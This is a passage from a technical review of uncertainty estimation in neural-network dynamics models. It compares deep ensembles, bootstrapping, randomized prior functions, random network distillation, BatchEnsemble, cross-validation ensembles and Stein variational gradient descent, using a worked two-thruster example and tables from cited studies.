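Wild's conclusion assumes a prior fixed before seeing the data. Empirical Bayes instead learns the prior from the data, usually by choosing the one that maximises p(D), the average of p(D | w) over the prior. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) places no restriction on this choice, so the best prior puts all its probability on the weight settings that fit the data best.

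These settings all have the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged and the posterior equals the prior. If every member of an ensemble fits the data as well as possible, one such prior gives each member equal probability and everything else zero. Averaging the members' predictions is then exact Bayesian averaging.

The mathematics is correct, but the result does very little to justify the ensemble's uncertainty estimates. For the thrusters, any distribution on the line w1 + w2 = 1.6 is an optimal prior. This includes ensembles with a variance of 2 or 200 for the untested command, and even a single network with weights (0.8, 0.8), which has an epistemic variance of 0. The argument also doesn't cover members trained with weight decay, since these no longer maximise the likelihood.

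Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues concede much of this, noting that infinitely many priors are optimal, that their result doesn't say which gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that such priors may be too strong because they make Bayesian updating trivial. They also cite work by Taiga Abe and others in which a single larger network, as accurate as an ensemble, gave equally good uncertainty estimates. This suggests that ensembles may owe much of their success to better accuracy. But a single network can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, which a planner may need to do.

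### Randomness in training and in the data

A frequentist would ask how much the prediction would change if someone retrained the network on new data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025, revised January 2026) uses this question to explain why ensembles work. Jain and Bates start from the bootstrap, which imitates new data by randomly reweighting the existing records before retraining. They prove that, as the dataset grows, the mutual information calculated from bootstrapped classifiers approaches the Bayesian value.

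Their expansion also shows that, with two possible outcomes, this mutual information is roughly the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. The same variance therefore produces about five times as much mutual information when the vehicle has a 95% chance of touching the dock as when it has a 50% chance.

Retrained networks differ because of both the reweighted data and the random seed, which sets the starting weights and data order. Jain and Bates split the bootstrap estimate into a component for each source. A deep ensemble keeps the data fixed and varies only the seed, so its estimate should match the seed component. They tested this on two sets of photographs (CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet), 900 images of skin lesions, and 120,000 news articles. The middle two columns give slopes of best-fit lines through the individual test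 inputs, and the last column gives the rank correlation between the ensemble estimate and the seed component.

| Dataset | Data component relative to seed component | Ensemble estimate relative to seed component | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

If we treat these slopes as ratios, the ensemble recovers about 78% of the bootstrap total on CIFAR-10 but only 54% on the skin lesions. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles succeed because they capture the larger component.

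The link to the Bayesian value is the weak point. The proof assumes a correct model whose weights the data can identify, and Jain and Bates admit that this is doubtful for deep networks. If the assumption held and training found the best weights, the seed would make no difference, as with the six thruster trials. The theorem therefore supports the bootstrap when the ensemble's own component is 0, but the experiments use networks in which that component dominates.

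They also suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce prediction uncertainty more than collecting more data would. This would be bad advice for the untested command, because adding members would bring the average prediction closer to 0, but the only way to find out whether 0 is right is to run a trial with the thrusters pushing against each other.

### Adding Bayesian structure to each member

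If an ensemble covers many modes but doesn't capture the width of each, making every member a small Bayesian approximation is a natural improvement. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, using image classification, film reviews and the prediction of molecular energies. They trained every network 30 times and built ensembles of up to 20 members. The molecular task is the closest to dynamics modelling because its networks output a mean and a variance.

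The table ranks plain ensembles and four variants from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) by log predictive density on test data that resemble the training data, averaged over all tasks. The first variant averages each member's weights over the last part of training and remains a point estimate. The second, SWAG, adds a Gaussian around that average. The other two put a Laplace approximation on the last layer, and one of them reshapes its Gaussian with a normalising flow, a learned transformation.

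| Type of member | 1 member | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Averaged weights | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Last-layer Laplace with flow | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Plain ensembles of 10 or 20 networks did best, although a single plain network did worst. On the molecular task, however, some Bayesian ensembles did slightly better than plain ones. Drawing more samples from each member did not change the result, and neither did learning how much weight to give each member, which produced almost equal weights. Shrinking the Gaussians around the members usually helped, so their width was part of the problem.

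One possible reason is that Jordahn's group tuned each member separately. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and each member's mean has an independent error with variance 1. A calibrated member would predict a total variance of 2. In a large ensemble, the members' errors average out, leaving only the noise variance of 1. But by the law of total variance, the ensemble's predicted variance is the 2 from each member plus the spread of 1 between members, or 3. The ensemble is therefore badly underconfident even though every member is calibrated. Jordahn and colleagues also mention crude approximations and poor priors as possible causes, and their experiments don't determine which explanation is right.

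The ranking changed on unfamiliar data. The test measured how well each method's uncertainty separated familiar test inputs from those of another dataset, such as house numbers for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Bayesian ensembles did slightly better on this test, even with 10 or 20 members, but their predictions on familiar data were somewhat worse. No single Bayesian method was best throughout. The averaged-weight ensemble beat SWAG on the molecular task, so the benefit there came from better point estimates and not from the added Gaussians.

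The practical advice is to use a plain ensemble if there is enough memory for many members, and to consider a last-layer approximation if there isn't. SWAG needs far more memory, because in most of the tests it stored 100 past weight settings for every member.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation estimates how unfamiliar an input is without an ensemble. Yuri Burda and others introduced it in 2019 for exploration in reinforcement learning. It uses two networks of the same design that start with independent random weights. The target network stays fixed, while the predictor network learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the logged inputs. The predictor's error should be small on inputs like those in the log and remain large elsewhere.

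Until recently, nobody had shown what quantity this error estimates. Zanger and colleagues proved that, in the infinite-width limit, half the expected squared error equals the variance of a plain deep ensemble. The factor of one half arises because the target and the predictor each contribute a randomly initialized function, whereas ensemble variance reflects only one.

The same result holds for the thrusters, without infinite width. Suppose the target has weights v1 and v2 and the predictor has weights u1 and u2, all drawn from a standard normal distribution. Training at (1, 1) makes u1 + u2 equal v1 + v2, so the error for the tested command is 0, but it leaves u1 − u2 at its starting value. The error for the untested command is therefore (u1 − u2) − (v1 − v2), which has a variance of 4, and half of that is 2.

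The method has the ensemble's faults as well as its variance. It never uses the measured outcomes, so it can't capture uncertainty caused by noise in them, and the starting distribution again acts as the prior. It also doesn't predict the vehicle's behavior, so the engineer still needs a separate dynamics model.

A single error is a noisy estimate, so practical versions give both networks several outputs and average the squared errors. Zanger's group proved that, with K outputs, half this average has the same distribution as the sample variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. An estimate from four outputs would be as noisy as one from the engineer's five-member ensemble. The proof requires the outputs to be statistically independent even though they share hidden layers. This holds in the infinite-width limit because the hidden features don't change during training. In a network of ordinary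 width, the outputs' errors may be correlated, and extra outputs may then improve the estimate less than extra ensemble members would.

Zanger and colleagues also designed a different target function. With it, the errors follow the exact posterior predictive distribution, centred on 0, in the same limit. A version with several outputs can draw independent posterior samples. As with He's modification of ensembles, the Bayesian result comes from changing the random functions at the start.

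### Members that share weights

Five separate networks take about five times the memory and computation of one. BatchEnsemble, which Yeming Wen and others introduced in 2020, reduces this by sharing one weight matrix per layer among all members. Each member has its own short vectors that rescale the layer's inputs and outputs. In a layer with p inputs and q outputs, an extra member adds p + q numbers instead of p × q. For the dynamics model with 43,200 weights, five plain members need 216,000 weights, while BatchEnsemble needs 47,280.

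Members that share nearly all their weights may also share their errors. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, report that BatchEnsemble matches deep ensembles on tabular and time-series data with much less computation. One of their tests used Californian data scaled between 0 and 1. To create a shift, they removed the most extreme 2.5% of values of two important inputs from the training set and tested on them. The table gives average variances. The last column is the square of the reported root mean squared error, which would equal the total variance in a calibrated model.

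| Method | Epistemic variance, ordinary data | Epistemic variance, shifted data | Total variance, shifted data | Squared error, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.111 | about 0.03 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.001 | 0.386 | 0.417 | about 0.03 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.013 | 0.176 | 0.226 | about 0.29 |
| Single network | 0 | 0 | 0.044 | about 0.29 |

The two kinds of ensemble were equally accurate, but BatchEnsemble's epistemic variance on shifted data was only about a fifth of the deep ensemble's. Both overestimated their average squared error, the deep ensemble by more, so BatchEnsemble's smaller variance isn't necessarily a fault. The deep ensemble still had the best likelihood score, with BatchEnsemble close behind. On a second dataset, on diabetes, the shift barely changed any method's uncertainty or accuracy.

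Blørstad and colleagues note, however, that Zamyatin and others (2026) found BatchEnsemble worse than deep ensembles at image classification, which contradicts Wen's original results. An engineer who wants to use BatchEnsemble to save memory should therefore compare it with a deep ensemble on trials outside her log, since the two can look the same on familiar data.

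## Bootstrapping and random prior functions

The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, gives each ensemble member different data so that the members don't all fit the same noise. *Bootstrapped model learning and error correction for planning with uncertainty* (Ovalle and Lucas, 2020) used a version of it for a dynamics model of a small Pac-Man game. The standard procedure has three steps.

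1. From a log of N records, draw N at random with replacement, so that some records appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit a model to this resample.
3. Repeat both steps K times and read the spread of the K predictions as uncertainty.

The engineer's three measurements, 0.6, 1.6 and 2.6, have 27 equally likely ordered resamples. One is (0.6, 0.6, 2.6), which has an average of 1.267. If every refit starts with both weights at 0 and uses gradient descent without weight decay, both weights end at half the resample's average. The model then predicts that average for the tested command and 0 for the untested one. Over all 27 resamples, the variance of the predictions is 0.222 for the tested command and 0 for the untested one. The exact posterior variances are 0.286 and 2. Drawing more resamples would leave the variance for the untested command at 0, because every trial in every resample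 has both thrusters at 1.

### What the bootstrap estimates

The bootstrap treats the log as a stand-in for the real system and estimates how much a fit would vary if someone collected a new log in the same way. For the tested command, the correct variance is 1/3, because the fit is an average of three measurements. The bootstrap gives 0.222 because measurements scatter less around their own average than around the true value. With N measurements, the bootstrap estimate averages (N − 1)/N times the correct variance. That factor is 2/3 here and close to 1 for a long log.

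A posterior describes which weights are plausible given the observed data, whereas the bootstrap estimates how much predictions would vary if new data were collected from the same vehicle. For the untested command, the bootstrap correctly estimates this variation as 0. If a hundred engineers each ran three trials at (1, 1) and trained from weights of 0, all of them would predict 0 for the thrusters in opposition, and that prediction could be wrong.

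The two quantities are often nearly the same when the data determine every weight. Jain and Bates drew 100 posterior samples for a logistic regression with two weights, refitted the model to 100 bootstrapped datasets, and got almost the same set of curves. Their theorem about large datasets doesn't apply to the thruster log, because the log leaves w1 − w2 undetermined no matter how long it gets.

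Deep networks can have the same blind spot. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, fitted small networks to 11 points spaced evenly from −1 to 1. The outcome was 0 at every point except the last, where it was 5. The bootstrapped networks disagreed widely for inputs above 1, since resampling changes how much weight the last point gets. They hardly disagreed for inputs below −1, because the outcomes near that end are 0 in every resample.

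Random starting weights can create the missing disagreement among the networks, as they do in a plain ensemble, but weight decay removes it. *A Variational View on Bootstrap Ensembles as Bayesian Inference* (2020) cites several studies in which bootstrapped deep networks failed to capture the uncertainty implied by the prior.

### Noisy targets and a draw from the prior

As a remedy, Osband and colleagues propose giving each member its own random draw from the prior, in a form that training can't erase. They prove that this gives exact posterior samples for a linear model with Gaussian noise.

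To train one member, the engineer draws weights w̃ from her prior and adds fresh noise zᵢ to each measurement yᵢ, with the same variance as the real noise. She then minimises

Σ (yᵢ + zᵢ − xᵢ·w)² + |w − w̃|²

where xᵢ is the command in trial i. The last term is weight decay that pulls towards w̃ instead of 0. In general its strength is the noise variance divided by the prior variance, and here both are 1. At the minimum the slope is 0, which gives

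(XᵀX + I)·w = Xᵀ(y + z) + w̃

Here X has one row per trial and I is the identity matrix. Call the matrix on the left A. For three trials at (1, 1) it is [[4, 3], [3, 4]], the posterior's precision matrix. The solution is

w = A⁻¹·(Xᵀy + Xᵀz + w̃)

Both z and w̃ have mean 0, so the average solution is A⁻¹Xᵀy, which is the posterior mean. The term Xᵀz has covariance XᵀX and w̃ has covariance I. The two are independent, so their covariances add up to A, and

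covariance of w = A⁻¹·(XᵀX + I)·A⁻¹ = A⁻¹·A·A⁻¹ = A⁻¹

This is the posterior covariance. Since w is also Gaussian, each trained member is an exact draw from the posterior.

For the thrusters, the solution splits into two parts:

w1 + w2 = [6 · (average noisy measurement) + (w̃1 + w̃2)] / 7

w1 − w2 = w̃1 − w̃2

For the tested command, the added noise contributes (36/49)·(1/3), or 0.245, to the variance, and the prior draw contributes 2/49, or 0.041. For the untested command, the prior draw contributes the entire variance of 2. The table shows the result of leaving out the noise or the prior draw, or of resampling the trials instead of adding noise.

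| How the members differ | Epistemic variance, tested command | Epistemic variance, untested command |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise, all pulled towards 0 | 0.245 | 0 |
| No added noise, each pulled towards its own prior draw | 0.041 | 2 |
| Added noise and prior draws (equals the exact posterior) | 0.286 | 2 |
| Resampled trials and prior draws | 0.204 | 2 |

### Prior functions in a deep network

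The same calculation has a second form. Write w as w̃ + v and train only v, with ordinary weight decay towards 0. The prediction for a command x is then x·w̃ + x·v, the sum of a fixed random function and a trained correction. In a linear model this changes nothing. In a deep network the two forms differ, and Osband's group mainly recommend the second:

prediction of member k = fₖ(x) + β · pₖ(x)

Here pₖ is a network with fixed random weights, fₖ is an ordinary trainable network, and β sets the scale of the prior. Training adjusts fₖ until the sum fits that member's version of the data. Near the data, fₖ has to cancel pₖ's output, but elsewhere it doesn't have to, so the members disagree there.

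For a deep network, the proof fails at the step that solves for w. In a linear model, setting the gradient of the loss to zero gives an equation that is linear in the weights, so the solution is a fixed matrix times the random terms, and its covariance follows. A deep network's best weights are a nonlinear function of the noise and the prior draw, so their distribution may not match the posterior even if training finds the best weights every time.

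An example with one weight shows how large the error can be. Suppose the weight has a standard normal prior, and nearly noise-free data give the likelihood two equally sharp peaks, at 0 and 3. The posterior probability of 3 is only 1.1%, because the prior density is much lower there. The randomised fit ends at whichever peak is closer to w̃, so it ends at 3 when w̃ exceeds 1.5, which happens in 6.7% of draws. If a command's predicted outcome equals the weight, the correct variance of that outcome is 0.098, but the ensemble's is 0.561.

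Osband and his co-authors call their proof for linear models a sanity check and accept that the method does not give an exact posterior for deep networks. Later work by He and two colleagues gives a similar method a posterior interpretation for infinitely wide networks, which behave during training like models that are linear in their weights.

### Exploration with sparse rewards

The 2018 experiments used networks that predict the long-run reward of each action, not the next state. At the start of each episode, the agent picked one ensemble member at random, and until the episode ended it took the actions for which that member predicted the most reward. An agent that has never seen a reward will therefore seek out an unvisited state only if some member predicts a reward there.

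The first test was a grid of N rows and N columns. The agent starts at the top left and drops one row per step while moving left or right. Each move right subtracts 0.01/N from the total, and the only reward, of 1, is at the far right, so the best possible total is 0.99. The action that moves the agent right is chosen at random for each cell, so the agent can't succeed by repeating one action. An agent that explores by moving at random needs on the order of 2^N episodes to find the reward.

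Osband's group compared three bootstrapped ensembles of 20 networks on grids with N between 5 and 60, with up to 500,000 episodes and five runs per size. One had no prior, one pulled each network's weights back towards their random starting values, and one had added prior functions. Only the ensemble with prior functions kept succeeding on large grids, and its learning time grew roughly as N³. At that rate, going from N = 10 to N = 20 multiplies the learning time by 8, compared with 1,024 for random moves.

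In a linear model, pulling the weights towards their starting values is equivalent to adding a prior function, but it performed poorly in deep networks. The group suggest that a penalty on thousands of weights is a weak way to control a network's few outputs. Starting weights also have to make training run smoothly, which may conflict with their role as a prior. The paper tests neither explanation directly.

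In the second test, a cart had to swing up a hanging pole. It earned a reward only while the pole was upright, nearly still and centred, and moving incurred a penalty of 0.1. Only the ensemble with prior functions ever achieved a positive total. The group also report that the prior made a critical difference in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, although they averaged only three runs.

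The results depended on β. On the cart, a small β left the agent standing still, and a large one slowed learning. The grid experiments used a β of 10, which in the thruster example would raise the variance for the untested command from 2 to 200. Exploration can succeed even when the variance is far too large, as long as it sends the agent somewhere new. These experiments are therefore good evidence for having a prior, but weak evidence that the stated uncertainty is the right size.

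### Does resampling help deep networks?

Resampling leaves out each record with a probability of about 37%, so each network trains on only about 63% of the distinct records. Lakshminarayanan's *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) gives this as a reason to train every member on the full log. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) had already reported that ensembles of image classifiers were less accurate with resampling than with random starting weights alone. Training on 31,500 distinct CIFAR-10 images, about 63% of the set, lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so most of the drop came from having fewer distinct images.

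Lost data is only part of the explanation. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) adjusted for the share of distinct records and still found no benefit from the bootstrap over simpler ensembles. Jain and Bates avoid losing data by giving every record a random positive weight, which yields a variance of 0.167 for the tested command. But in their classifiers, reweighting contributed less uncertainty than the random seed did.

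Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, object that Nixon's tests used small ensembles and data with little noise, and scored each prediction separately. The last point matters most for epistemic uncertainty. One model might give the untested command an epistemic variance of 2 and a noise variance of 1, while another attributes the whole variance of 3 to noise. If both predict a mean of 0, their predictions for one trial are identical. For two trials, the first model predicts outcomes with a correlation of 2/3, while the second predicts no correlation. If the first trial measures 3, the first model raises its prediction for the next one to 2, and the second model still predicts 0. Only a score for joint predictions, which cover several outcomes together, can distinguish the models.

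Dwaracherla's group also proved a limit on prior functions without resampling or added noise. For a linear model with the correct mean prediction, the KL divergence from the posterior to the ensemble's distribution is, on average, at least

½ · Σ ln[(1 + T·γ̄) / (1 + T·γᵢ)]

where T is the number of trials, γᵢ is the signal-to-noise ratio of the data in direction i, and γ̄ is the average of these ratios. The bound is 0 if all directions are equally informative. In the thruster log the ratio is 2 along w1 + w2 and 0 along w1 − w2, which gives a bound of 0.413. The ensemble reaches it by quadrupling the variance of its prior draws, and its variances are then 0.163 and 8, both wrong. Matching the tested command exactly would require a variance of 14 for the untested one.

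Their experiments with deep classifiers mostly follow this pattern. On synthetic problems with 100 inputs, prior functions clearly improved joint predictions but not separate ones. Resampling added nothing when they tuned the settings for each problem, but it helped when they used the same settings for all of them. It also helped when they made the noise uneven by flipping a quarter of the labels in one class.

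On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, resampling did not improve ensembles of ten, and dropping half the images for each member made them worse. When the group mislabelled a quarter of the images in five classes, prior functions did little, but keeping a random 75% or 90% of the images for each member improved joint predictions. Osband is a co-author of this paper, so it is partly a defence of his own method, and an independent replication would be valuable. For now, the results suggest that resampling rarely helps when the data are clean and evenly informative. Vehicle logs are seldom like that, because some manoeuvres are noisier or rarer than others.

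### Cross-validation folds used as an ensemble

Many researchers get an ensemble without extra training by reusing the networks from cross-validation. Five-fold cross-validation splits the data into five parts and trains five networks, each with a different part held out to measure its accuracy. *IRSDE-Despeckle* (2026), on cleaning up ultrasound images, reports the variance across five such networks as epistemic uncertainty.

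*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) audited 14 studies of uncertainty in medical image segmentation, which means outlining organs or tumours in scans. Ten used networks from cross-validation, each trained with a different part of the data held out, and seven of those called the result a deep ensemble. Kirscher and colleagues argue that disagreement between such networks mixes epistemic uncertainty with the effect of holding out different data from each one.

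A bootstrap also varies the data deliberately, so varying the data isn't a fault in itself. But the differences between the five cross-validation networks don't reflect how much a fit would change with a new log, because any two of the networks share three quarters of their training data. For a simple average such as the tested command, the variance between the five fits is only about a quarter of the variance between fits to independent logs.

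The disagreement between the networks can also depend on the value measured in a single trial. Suppose the engineer has four trials at (1, 1) and one at (1, −1), which measured 2, and trains every network from weights of 0. For the command (1, −1), four networks predict 2 and the one whose resample left out that trial predicts 0. The variance between them is 0.64, close to the exact posterior variance of 0.667. If the measurement had been 0.2 instead, the posterior variance would be the same, but the variance between the networks would fall to 0.0064. A deep ensemble without weight decay would give 0 in both cases.

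Kirscher and colleagues compared five cross-validation networks with a five-member deep ensemble on three datasets that several experts had labelled. Accuracy was nearly the same for both. In the table, the failure score is the average error on the remaining scans as a program sets aside those with the most disagreement. Lower is better for the first two measures. The last column shows how well each ensemble's uncertainty matched disagreement among the experts.

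| Dataset and ensemble | Calibration error | Failure score | Correlation with expert disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvic MRI, cross-validation | 0.193 | 0.097 | 0.544 |
| Pelvic MRI, deep ensemble | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.545 |
| Abdominal CT, cross-validation | 0.196 | 0.046 | 0.503 |
| Abdominal CT, deep ensemble | 0.183 | 0.044 | 0.492 |
| Retina photographs, cross-validation | 0.199 | 0.057 | 0.737 |
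| Retina photographs, deep ensemble | 0.179 | 0.055 | 0.729 |

The group recommends deep ensembles for calibration and for catching failures, and cross-validation networks for modelling ambiguity between experts. The evidence is strongest for calibration, where the difference was significant on all three datasets. None of the differences in the failure score was significant. Each member of the deep ensemble trained on all the data, while each cross-validation network trained on only 80%, so the extra data may explain part of the ensemble's better calibration.

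Reusing these networks also leaves the engineer with no trial on which to check whether their disagreement predicts their errors, because every record in the log was training data for four of the five. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) avoids this by training three networks on one fixed split with different seeds, which leaves a set of scans that none of them was trained on. Each network took about 29 hours to train, which helps explain why so many groups reuse networks they already have.

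## Stein variational gradient descent and ensembles that repel each other

The networks in a deep ensemble or a bootstrap train separately, so nothing prevents two of them from ending at the same solution. Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) trains the networks together and pushes them apart. Liu and Wang (2016), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, introduced it as a variational method that needs no fixed family of distributions such as Gaussians. It represents the posterior by n particles, each a complete weight setting, and repeatedly moves every particle w by a small multiple of

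φ(w) = (1/n) · Σⱼ [k(wⱼ, w) · ∇log p(wⱼ | D) + ∇ⱼ k(wⱼ, w)]

The sum runs over all the particles, including w itself, and ∇ⱼ is the slope with respect to wⱼ. The kernel k measures how similar two weight settings are. A common choice is exp(−|w − w′|²/2h), which is 1 for identical settings and close to 0 for distant ones. The bandwidth h sets the range over which particles influence each other.

The first term in the sum pulls each particle towards high posterior density, along an average of all the particles' slopes that gives nearby particles more weight. With this kernel, the second term equals (w − wⱼ)·k(wⱼ, w)/h, which pushes w away from particle j.

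With a single particle, the kernel value is 1 and the second term, which repels particles from each other, is 0, so the update is ordinary gradient ascent to the posterior's peak, the MAP setting. Liu and Wang count this as an advantage because MAP networks often predict well, so even a few particles can be useful. But a single particle gives an epistemic variance of 0 for every command.

### Two particles on the thruster posterior

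Suppose the engineer runs SVGD with two particles and h = 1. The slope of her log posterior at w is −A(w − m), where m is the posterior mean and A = [[4, 3], [3, 4]] is the precision matrix. The midpoint of the two particles moves to m from any start, so they end at m + δ and m − δ for some δ. They are then 2|δ| apart, and their kernel value is κ = exp(−2|δ|²). The particle at m + δ stops moving when

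−Aδ + κ·Aδ + 2κ·δ = 0, or (1 − κ)·Aδ = 2κ·δ

This requires Aδ to be a multiple of δ. Along the untested direction (1, −1), A multiplies a vector by 1, so 1 − κ = 2κ and κ = 1/3. Each particle's squared distance from the mean is therefore |δ|² = (ln 3)/2, or 0.549. For the untested command, the predictions differ from their mean by √2·|δ|, so the variance is 2|δ|² = ln 3, or 1.10. For the tested command, both particles predict 1.371, so the variance is 0.

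The forces also balance when the particles line up along the tested direction (1, 1), where A multiplies vectors by 7 and κ = 7/9. That balance is unstable because any small difference between the particles' values of w1 − w2 grows until the particles line up along the untested direction.

| Method | Epistemic variance, tested command | Epistemic variance, untested command |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.286 | 2 |
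| SVGD, one particle | 0 | 0 |
| SVGD, two particles | 0 | 1.10 |
| SVGD, three particles | 0.05 | 1.31 |

The shortfall for the untested command comes mostly from using so few particles. Two independent draws from the exact posterior would give 1 on average by the same formula, and dividing by n − 1 instead of n would raise 1.10 to 2.20. The variance for the tested command is 0 because two particles can spread along only one line, and repulsion spreads them along the posterior's broadest direction. Three particles settle in a flat triangle, which gives the tested command a little variance.

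The untested variance also depends on the bandwidth h. For two particles, it is h·ln(1 + 2/h), which is 1.82 for h = 10 and 0.30 for h = 0.1. Liu and Wang instead adjust h during training, using the median distance between particles, and their rule would give a variance of 1.39 here.

### What more particles guarantee

With infinitely many particles, SVGD updates a distribution q over the weights. Liu and Wang proved that φ is the direction that reduces KL(q || p) fastest among update functions of limited size that the kernel can represent. Mean-field inference also minimises this divergence, but it requires q to treat the weights as independent, and SVGD does not. For a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, φ is 0 everywhere only when q equals the posterior.

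A finite set of particles stops moving as soon as φ is 0 at each of them, which is a much weaker condition. For example, it holds if every particle is exactly at the posterior's peak. *Improved Finite-Particle Convergence Rates for Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2024) proves an upper bound on the kernel Stein discrepancy, which measures the mismatch between particles and posterior using the kernel and the slope of log p. The bound is proportional to 1/√n for n particles, so a hundred times as many particles reduce it tenfold. *Quantitative Local Convergence of Mean-Field Stein Variational Gradient Flow* (2026) guarantees a convergence speed for infinitely many particles, but this guarantee worsens exponentially with the number of weights unless the posterior also becomes smoother.

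SVGD can miss separate peaks even for a single weight. Liu and Wang started 100 particles far from a posterior with two peaks, and the particles reached both, but the peaks were 4 apart with a variance of 1 each, so they overlapped slightly. *Annealed Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2021) used a mixture of five Gaussians, and all the particles ended in the peak nearest their starting point, whatever the bandwidth. SVGD can therefore share a fault of plain ensembles, in which the starting distribution determines how many members reach each peak.

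### Variance collapse

As the number of weights D grows, SVGD particles bunch together near the peak of the target distribution. Zhuo, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, tested this with 50, 100 and 200 particles on a standard Gaussian. The particles' mean was correct, but their variance was too small, and the error grew with D.

The repulsion is weak in high dimensions because the particles are far apart. Two typical points from a standard Gaussian in D dimensions are about √(2D) apart. At distance r, the repulsion between two particles is (r/h)·exp(−r²/2h), which is at most 2/(e·r) whatever the bandwidth h. With 100 weights, r is about 14 and the repulsion is at most about 0.05, while the gradient of the log density, which pulls a typical particle towards the peak, has length about 10. Zhuo and colleagues proved that for Gaussian particles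 an upper bound on the repulsion falls roughly as 1/√D.

The repulsion from many particles adds up, so the outcome depends on the ratio of particles to weights. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Characterizing the High-dimensional Bias of Kernel-based Particle Inference Algorithms*, calculated the final variance v for a standard Gaussian with more weights than particles. They assumed that the converged particles are all about equally long and nearly perpendicular to each other. Every pair is then at a squared distance of about 2Dv. Setting h = Dv, in proportion to this distance, gives every pair a kernel value of 1/e. A particle at x, measured from the mean, experiences three forces, leaving out the common factor 1/n:

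- its own slope, −x
- the other particles' slopes, which add up to x/e because the particles' positions sum to about 0
- the repulsion, n·x/(e·D·v)

These balance when

v = n / ((e − 1)·D), or about 0.58·n/D

The correct value of v is 1, but with 20 particles and 100 weights it is 0.12. If a dynamics model with 43,200 weights had a standard Gaussian posterior, 20 particles would give each weight a variance of about 0.0003. Real posteriors have other shapes, so the formula indicates the size of the problem but cannot correct a particular model's estimate. *Understanding the Variance Collapse of SVGD in High Dimensions* (2022), a later paper by the same group, also relies on nearly perpendicular particles.

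Measurements in *Particle-based Variational Inference with Preconditioned Functional Gradient Flow* (2022) broadly follow the predicted decline with dimension.

| Dimensions of the standard Gaussian | Variance from SVGD | Correct variance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 60 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1 |

The first three values fall almost exactly as 1/D. At 100 dimensions that rule would give 0.07, so the measured collapse was even worse.

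Ba and colleagues also asked why the pull and the repulsion fail to balance at the right variance. If the particles were fresh samples from the posterior, the two terms would cancel on average. But the mean squared sampling error of the pull grows in proportion to D, while that of the repulsion shrinks as 1/D. SVGD reuses the same particles at every step, so the errors in the pull never average out. When they drew fresh particles for each step, ten were enough to recover the correct variance, but the computation grew with the square of the number of steps.

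### Repairs in weight space

One set of fixes makes the kernel compare fewer dimensions at a time. Zhuo's message-passing version updates each variable using only those it directly depends on. This suits models with sparse dependencies, but in a fully connected network the data make nearly every weight depend on every other. *Augmented Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2023) does not require knowing the dependencies in advance. *Sliced Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2020) compares particles along one-dimensional projections and recovers the correct Gaussian variance with 50, 100 or 200 particles. A method that projects onto subspaces and another that replaces the kernel with a trained function both kept the variance between 0.97 and 1.01 in the tests with up to 100 dimensions.

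Adding random noise also helps. *Long-time asymptotics of noisy SVGD outside the population limit* (2024) proves that noisy SVGD converges to the posterior without collapsing to its peaks. The particles then behave more like interacting Markov chains, and users have to run them long enough to converge. *Stein transport for Bayesian inference* (2024) moves particles gradually from prior to posterior. Its basic version severely overstated the variance, but adding about 20 SVGD correction steps made it fairly accurate.

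For a Gaussian posterior, changing the kernel is enough to correct the variance. The linear kernel k(w, w′) = w·w′ + 1 produces a repulsion that does not fade with distance, and in 20 dimensions it gave a variance of 1.01, compared with 0.35 for the Gaussian kernel. Liu, Ghosal and colleagues prove convergence for kernels of this type in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of Gaussian–Stein Variational Gradient Descent*. On the thrusters, three particles that don't lie on one line reach equilibrium only when their mean and covariance equal the posterior's, which gives exactly 0.286 and 2. The same argument requires one more particle than there are weights, so the dynamics model would need 43,201 particles. A linear kernel also can't match features of the posterior beyond its mean and covariance.

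Second-order variants use the curvature of −log p(w | D) to rescale the updates, as *Globalized Constrained Stein Variational Inference for Diverse Feasible Robot Motion Planning* (2026) explains. A matrix-valued kernel can build the same rescaling into the repulsion. If the engineer rescales the weights by her precision matrix, the posterior has the same width in every direction, and the line between her two particles keeps its starting direction. Averaged over uniformly distributed starting directions in the rescaled weights, the variances are 0.08 for the tested command and 0.55 for the untested one. Both are about 27% of the exact values, so rescaling removes the imbalance between commands but not the underestimate caused by having too few particles.

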